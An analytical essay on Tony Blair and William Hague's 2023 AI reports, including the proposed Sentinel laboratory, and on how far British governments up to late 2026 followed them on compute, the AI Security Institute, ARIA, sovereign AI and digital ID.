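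In 2023, a tenfold larger order of accelerators would in practice have gone to Nvidia, the American company whose products The Economist called the only ones worth using for the time being. To rely less on American AI companies, Britain would have had to rely more on an American chipmaker. In February, Blair and Hague hoped that Graphcore, a Bristol chip designer, could provide a domestic alternative. In June they wrote that relying solely on imported chips "may not be wise" and asked for an outside review, to take no more than six months, of whether to subsidise British production even if the chips were not cutting-edge.

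A partial answer to this objection is that stockpiled chips give a country some protection. Chips it has already installed keep working if the supplier turns hostile, whereas a foreign company can withdraw access to its model overnight. But the table above suggests that, at the faster pace, little of this protection would remain within a few years.

### Sentinel

The laboratory changed more than any other proposal between the two reports. In February it was to be an "elite public-sector research effort" modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind, so that the state would have expertise in general-purpose AI and own some of it. In June it became Sentinel, whose staff would study the most capable models and would not try to advance the frontier unless safety improved as well.

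Blair and Hague gave Sentinel three objectives:

- Find ways to examine, control and contain advanced AI, and work out how to regulate it at the same time. Some of the tests would stay secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.
- Keep Britain and its partners close enough to the cutting edge to get trusted advice, for example on whether superintelligent AI was likely within two years. Sentinel could also help to coordinate a slowdown.
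- Fund a wider range of research, especially into algorithms that people can interpret and control, because private companies were concentrating on large language models.

They also set conditions for Sentinel, and thought it would probably fail if ministers ignored any of them. It needed enough money to work at the cutting edge. It needed the legal freedoms of ARIA, the high-risk research agency, and a technical leader, perhaps from a leading company. It also needed tight security to contain dangerous models and stop them leaking.

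Blair and Hague cited DeepMind to indicate what a laboratory like Sentinel might cost. Before its merger with another Google team, DeepMind had been spending about £1 billion a year, mostly on salaries and compute. That was ten times the entire initial budget of the government's Taskforce. Blair and Hague wrote that it was better not to fund such a laboratory at all than to fund it too poorly to matter globally. If training costs kept climbing, even £1 billion a year would have bought less and less influence.

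It is also hard to understand frontier AI without advancing it, because researchers who find out why a model fails often learn how to make it work better. Sentinel's third objective raises this problem, since Blair and Hague hoped that the new algorithms, once scaled up, would match the abilities of existing ones. They would have allowed such progress as long as it made AI safer, which leaves the laboratory's own scientists to decide whether it does.

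Blair and Hague described Sentinel as a loose equivalent of CERN for AI that would become the "brain" of an international regulator, much like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for nuclear power. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, pools money from many governments for machines that few could afford alone. It publishes its findings, whereas Sentinel would have needed far more secrecy. The IAEA's inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Sentinel's staff would have had a harder job, because nuclear inspectors can weigh and count uranium, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can make another.

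At first, companies might only pledge to hand over their models for analysis, but Blair and Hague suggested that international law could later make this compulsory for the largest developers. They wanted Britain to launch the laboratory straight away and invite other countries to join, with the international regulator following in about five years.

The formula "regulation is research; research is regulation" in the June report links the two models. Nobody yet knew how to test an advanced AI system properly, so an inspector with a checklist would be useless, and a regulator would have to do its own research. This is probably the most original argument in either report. It depends on how poorly people understand AI and would be just as strong without the comparison with the Industrial Revolution.

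Times Higher Education's *Blair and Hague urge creation of new national AI laboratory* (2023) presented the proposed laboratory, Sentinel, as a way to reduce Britain's heavy reliance on Google DeepMind. Sentinel would also have taken over the AI work of the Alan Turing Institute, which Blair and Hague accused of failing to keep Britain at the cutting edge. Yet one of their main reasons for putting Sentinel in Britain was the talent that DeepMind had drawn to London, and they suggested hiring Sentinel's head from a company like DeepMind. Sentinel would therefore have had to recruit from the big AI companies while giving ministers independent advice about them.

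### The same comparison, different policies: the dispute of May 2026

Three years later, Blair used the comparison again to criticise his own party's government. In *The Labour Party Is Playing With Fire Over Its Future*, Blair (2026) asked whether Britain was living through the equivalent of the 19th-century Industrial Revolution and, if so, whether it was "remotely meeting the scale of that challenge". He asked readers to consider how much Britain had changed between 1826 and 1926, and again by 2026. He wrote that AI would bring change on that scale, but much faster.

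Blair's policies now differed from those he had drawn from the comparison in 2023. His ten-point agenda included planning reform, lower welfare spending and putting cheap energy ahead of net zero. His top priority was reorganising the whole of government around the technological revolution, and he still wanted specialist officials and ministers from outside Parliament. But the agenda did not include public compute, sovereign AI or a national laboratory. In the long run he wanted lower taxes and spending, and a government that was "enabling not directing".

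A few days later, Blair (2026) explained part of the change in *The Future Demands a Radical Response*. He wrote that American giants had led the first wave of AI and that everyone would use their technology "whether we like it or not". He saw Britain's chance in applying that technology, and expected most of the innovation to come from private companies. In 2023 he and Hague had called complete dependence on such suppliers a risk to national security.

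Wes Streeting, a former health secretary who was preparing to run for the Labour leadership, accepted the historical comparison but rejected Blair's conclusions. In The Guardian's *Blair wants to leave our future to the markets* (2026), he agreed that AI would change work and government "as profoundly as steam power or electricity" had changed the world. But he objected that Blair had treated inequality as a side issue, when Streeting saw it as the cause of the crisis in Western democracies. An automated summary, AllMind's *Blair wants to leave our future to the markets*, lists his remedies as higher taxes on wealth, tougher competition law, better training, and more national control over AI and data. If the summary is right, Streeting was closer than Blair to the 2023 position on sovereignty. He disagreed with Blair even though Kenyon (2026), writing in the New Statesman, placed him nearest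 to Blair's politics of the three senior Labour figures who replied.

The criticism about inequality is partly fair. Blair's essay opens with Labour's promise to spread power and wealth, and he proposed retraining for workers whose jobs AI would affect. But he said little about who would own the gains, and he didn't write that AI could become "a new source of inequality" until the follow-up. The Labour MP Liam Byrne drew on the Industrial Revolution to address ownership in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026). He compared American protests against data centres with the burning of the Albion Mill, London's first steam-powered mill. Many people blamed the fire on local millers who feared for their trade. Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund that would help to pay for the new machines and share the wealth from them.

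Andy Burnham, then mayor of Greater Manchester, focused less on AI than on the previous 40 years. According to City AM's *Burnham hits back at Blair with more state control for ‘good growth’*, he agreed with Blair that growth was important but considered the essay's failure to discuss living standards since 2008 a "gaping omission". He also asked how deregulation could be the cure when poor regulation had caused the financial crisis, and called for "strong public control and direction", as quoted in Newswav's *Life for Britons is much harder than it used to be*. He gave Manchester's buses as an example.

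Keir Starmer, still prime minister, defended clean energy by arguing that imported fossil fuels were driving up bills, according to Newswav's *Keir Starmer defends approach to AI and energy*. His argument addressed a practical part of Blair's case, since Blair wanted cheaper power partly so that Britain could take advantage of AI.

Edgerton and Williams (2026) criticised Blair's agenda in *The limits of Andy Burnham*, published six weeks before Burnham became prime minister. They called the agenda "lobby-funded" and deregulationist, and complained that no faction in the Labour Party had a serious alternative.

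## What British governments did, and how much of it came from the reports

Blair and Hague's February report cannot have prompted some of what the government did, because the government acted first. Sunak created the science department two weeks before the report came out. He had also commissioned the review of Britain's computing needs while he was still chancellor. Blair and Hague noted this and urged ministers to carry out the review's recommendations "in full and with haste". The reviewers therefore have a better claim than Blair and Hague to credit for the £900 million that the government set aside in March 2023 for an exascale supercomputer.

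It is harder to tell whether the Foundation Model Taskforce came from the reports. Ministers launched it with £100 million two months after the February report. They wanted it to build up sovereign capabilities in large AI models and bring those models into public services, which is close to what Blair and Hague had recommended. The report may have influenced them, but ChatGPT had been out for nearly five months by then, and ministers could easily have reached the same idea on their own.

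Several things that look like results of the June report predate it. Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety six days before the report came out. On 12 June, the day before publication, he told London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would open their models to British safety researchers. The Independent's article on the report, *UK should set up ‘national lab’ to become world leader in AI*, noted that Sunak already wanted Britain to be the home of AI regulation.

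### From the Taskforce to the AI Security Institute

In June Blair and Hague praised the Taskforce and asked ministers to give it more money, let it choose its own staff and grant it the legal freedoms of the Vaccine Taskforce. They wanted it to explore where it could be useful, then take a short list of priorities to the prime minister for approval. They also insisted that its head report directly to the prime minister.

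Blair singled out this last request at a public discussion later that month, transcribed in Chatham House's *Global AI Governance*. Ian Hogarth, whom the government named chair of the Taskforce on 18 June, did get a direct line to Sunak. But when Times Higher Education covered the June report, it described the Taskforce as already reporting to the prime minister, so ministers may have settled the matter before Blair and Hague raised it. Martha Lane-Fox, whose work led to the Government Digital Service, also wanted this. She told the Chatham House audience that her own project had needed the prime minister's authority to get anything done.

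Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the Financial Times in April 2023, two months before Blair and Hague proposed Sentinel. In it he warned against a race to "God-like AI" and suggested confining the riskiest research to one highly secure facility.

Under Hogarth, the Taskforce focused on the risks of advanced AI. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023 and made it the permanent AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* linked the new name to Britain's refusal in Paris that week to sign a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, and presented both as a turn away from regulation. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, emphasised national security and protection from crime in a statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*,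 2025).

The AI Security Institute's main job is to test powerful models before companies release them. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, compare this to crash-testing a car. They report that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

In July 2026 Burnham moved the AI Security Institute into the Cabinet Office as he broke up the science department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* also announced an AI Taskforce, separate from the one of 2023, and a prime ministerial adviser on AI, both in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Jade Leung became vice-chair of the Institute and security adviser to the new taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

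This is close to what Blair and Hague wanted in June 2023, when they asked for a science and technology team in Number 10 that would start with AI. The Institute for Government's assessment also supports their doubts about the science department, which it agrees struggled at first to influence the rest of government. But Burnham is unlikely to have been following Blair, whose programme he had publicly rejected two months earlier, and he abolished a department that Blair and Hague had welcomed.

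The crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such reorganisations take about 12 months, which he equated to three generations of frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

### How much of Sentinel exists

The AI Security Institute examines other people's models and advises ministers, as Sentinel would have done. On 29 November 2026 its directors sent Burnham the warning published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read some of it to MPs the next day, including the line "AI companies are now using AI to build their next models", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) that the institute also found "significant limitations" in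 current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems.

Burnham responded by calling on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, a principle set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He wants a deal through the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Blair and Hague had imagined the laboratory helping to coordinate a slowdown, but Burnham is using its advice to support ordinary diplomacy.

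The biggest difference is in legal power. Blair and Hague envisaged compulsory access in the long run, but the AI Security Institute still depends on companies' consent. Anthropic showed trust by giving the institute early access to Mythos, but the company could have refused.

There is also a large gap in funding. In October 2026 HM Treasury promised the AI Security Institute an extra £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Even if ministers spent it all in one year, it would be 12% of DeepMind's old annual budget, the yardstick for Sentinel. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Mike Dixon estimated that leading companies were spending about £500 billion a year on AI and Britain 0.3% as much, which works out at £1.5 billion.

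A testing body needs less money than a company that trains models, but its costs are rising too. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises a briefing in which the AI Security Institute explained that low-budget tests can underestimate what a model can do. A model that fails to break into a network after one hour of computing may succeed after a hundred hours. This supports Blair and Hague's worry about underfunding, even for a laboratory that never trains a frontier model.

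The AI Security Institute also lacks the independence planned for Sentinel. It has remained inside government departments, and its first chair was an investor rather than a technical expert from a frontier company. ARIA took on part of Sentinel's third objective, research into safer kinds of AI, and started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI.

Internationally, the AI Security Institute has done more to build scientific consensus than to regulate. Cavanaugh and Singer credit it with bringing together over 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, with advisers from more than 30 governments. This is closer to how climate scientists report to governments than to CERN or nuclear inspection. Cavanaugh and Singer also write that an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people, who check and certify AI systems, has grown up around the institute. Blair and Hague had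 hoped for such an industry, but the government had published a plan for one before either of their reports.

### Eight recommendations

The table tracks eight of the reports' recommendations up to December 2026. "Evidence of influence" means evidence that the 2023 reports changed what ministers did, not just that ministers did something similar.

| Recommendation | What happened | Who else urged it | Evidence of influence |
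|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce head reports to the prime minister | Hogarth did so from June 2023 | Lane-Fox; ministers may already have decided | Weak |
| Dissolve the AI Council, a panel of outside advisers | The government closed it in 2023 | Few others in public | Moderate: a specific request and a quick result |
| Wind down the Alan Turing Institute's AI work | Ministers instead pushed it towards defence and security in July 2025 | Earlier critics of the institute | Weak |
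| 30,000 accelerators, and exascale within a year | Bristol machine with 5,448 accelerators opened in July 2025; Edinburgh exascale plan cancelled in August 2024, revived in June 2025 | The government's compute review, with a lower target for accelerators and a later date for exascale | Weak |
| Sovereign AI | Sovereign AI Unit set up in 2025; extra £60 million for its fund in October 2026 | BT, among others | Moderate for the general idea; none for a state-built model |
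| An AI regulator | None by December 2026 | Labour promised binding rules in 2024 | None |
| £2 billion a year for ARIA | Still far short in 2026 | ARIA's early supporters | None |
| Digital ID | Starmer announced a scheme in September 2025; Burnham moved to drop it in July 2026 | Labour Together, a think tank | Moderate for Blair's long campaign; weak for the report |

Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine, has less than a fifth of the accelerator chips that Blair and Hague asked for, and it opened about 13 months after their one-year deadline for exascale. If the frontier had doubled every six months, as they assumed, it would have grown to about 4.5 times its size in those 13 months. The smaller size and the delay together would leave Britain with roughly a twenty-fifth of the relative position they wanted, before allowing for better chips.

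In October 2023 the Conservatives chose Edinburgh as the site for an exascale supercomputer. Labour cancelled the project ten months later because it considered the £800 million commitment unfunded, then revived it with up to £750 million in June 2025, more than two years after the first report.

The Turing Institute's director, Adrian Smith, immediately resisted the call to wind down its AI work. He called the comments "ill-informed", complained to Times Higher Education that the Tony Blair Institute had not consulted widely, and asked for significant new investment in AI research instead. Two years later, a different government pushed the Turing Institute towards defence, which went some way towards shrinking its general role in AI, but for a different purpose.

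Ministers have pursued sovereign AI mostly by buying stakes in companies. The fund backs British firms, including some that design chips, whereas Blair and Hague wanted the state to develop general-purpose models. The government's language has stayed closer to the report's. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that Britain could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas", which echoes the February report's warning against becoming "entirely dependent on external providers". But the same Treasury package included an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the state and up to £200 million in model credits from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

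ARIA's budget reflected the government's priorities more than a shortage of research money. Blair and Hague requested £2 billion a year for the agency, but its first budget was £800 million spread over several years. Cavanaugh and Singer call it a "billion-pound" agency, though even a billion pounds every year would be half the request. The government set a record £86 billion research budget for 2026 to 2030, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle*. Giving ARIA £2 billion in each of those four years would have taken about 9% of it.

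Britain still has no AI regulator for a laboratory to advise. In *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, Barker (2026) expects 2027 to be hugely important for regulation. Burnham's principle of human control is a starting point for rules, but it does not yet legally bind companies.

Digital ID came closest to success before it failed. Starmer at first wanted to make it compulsory for proving the right to work, but retreated from compulsion in January 2026. That July, Computer Weekly ran a headline reporting that Burnham's government would drop the scheme. Digital identity remains a policy area in Whitehall, now under the culture department.

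Ministers tended to reject or shrink the requests that were most distinctively Blair and Hague's, such as 30,000 accelerators or £2 billion a year for ARIA. They were more willing to do what other people also wanted. Closing the AI Council was an exception, but it was only an advisory panel and so was easy to close.

### People, praise and rival explanations

The best evidence that the reports influenced government is that people who worked on them went into it. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a co-author of the February report, became a policy adviser to the technology secretary in 2023 and helped set up the AI Safety Institute and the national research computing programme. Kirsty Innes, a contributor to the June report, later worked at Labour Together, which proposed a digital "BritCard" in June 2025. She then became an adviser to Liz Kendall, who was technology secretary from September 2025.

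The reports could plausibly have influenced the most important decisions through Rajkumar's move. But he was an AI researcher himself, and might well have given ministers the same advice if he had never worked with Blair. The appointments show that the Tony Blair Institute and the government drew on the same small group of specialists, but not which ideas began with the reports.

Ministerial praise is weaker evidence of the report's influence. Chloe Smith, the acting technology secretary, called *A New National Purpose* "compelling" in a video for the Chatham House discussion in June 2023. But the Tony Blair Institute was a partner in that event, along with Microsoft, and Smith also complimented Lane-Fox and Chatham House. A polite minister would have praised the report there even if it hadn't changed her mind.

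Warnings from AI companies and researchers better explain the turn towards safety. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, left Google in May to speak freely about the dangers. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and six days later all three signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

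These warnings also help to explain why the government and the reports changed in the same direction. The Taskforce shifted from building British capabilities to testing for danger, and Blair and Hague's proposed laboratory made a similar shift in roughly the same months. Sunak had already announced the safety summit and the agreements on access to models when the June version of their proposal came out, which suggests that the reports did not lead the government to change.

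Similar claims of influence are common in British politics. Liam Byrne, who questioned Burnham at the November 2026 hearing, wrote that a parliamentary report published a fortnight earlier had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted. The report may have helped, but Burnham had also received the AI Security Institute's letter the day before. When several people give a prime minister similar advice, we can't tell whose advice counted just because the policy resembles it.

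The Tony Blair Institute's largest effect was probably to make these ideas respectable to both main parties. A Labour minister could keep a body the Conservatives had created without seeming to adopt a Conservative project. That effect would be very hard to measure, and Sunak's safety summit had already given Labour another reason to keep the AI Safety Institute.

### Larry Ellison's money

Some critics explain the Tony Blair Institute's enthusiasm for technology by its funding. Its largest known donor is Larry Ellison, co-founder of the American software and cloud-computing company Oracle. In September 2025 an investigation by Lighthouse Reports and the New Statesman found that Ellison's foundation had given the institute $130 million between 2021 and 2023 and had since pledged another $218 million, a total of about £257 million. Ellison was therefore a major funder when both 2023 reports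 came out.

The concern is most specific for health data. In February 2023 Blair and Hague wanted the NHS to replace its planned network of linked local databases with a single national system, and suggested charging life-sciences companies for access to the data where appropriate. Oracle had bought Cerner, a large supplier of hospital records software, the year before, so an Oracle-backed organisation was recommending a kind of system that Oracle might hope to sell. This is a conflict of interest even if Ellison never asked for the recommendation, but the policy could still be right.

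Other parts of the reports would have been less welcome to a cloud company. Blair and Hague wanted providers of very large amounts of compute to check who their customers were, much as banks do. They also proposed that AI laboratories report their largest training runs, and warned that companies that controlled advanced AI could become more powerful than the state. These positions are hard to explain if Ellison simply paid for favourable policies.

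In May 2026 Blair replied to the charge, writing that he believed in the technological revolution "not because my Institute has been bought off by tech bros", but because he was studying what was happening and found its implications astonishing. The dates partly support him, since he was arguing for a politics built around technology in 2017 and comparing it with the Industrial Revolution in 2019, before the donations that the investigation counted. But his sincerity answers only part of the criticism. A donor who agrees with Blair can still pay for far more staff, reports and meetings with ministers than Blair's critics can afford, which gives one view of AI an advantage that has little to do with the strength of its arguments.
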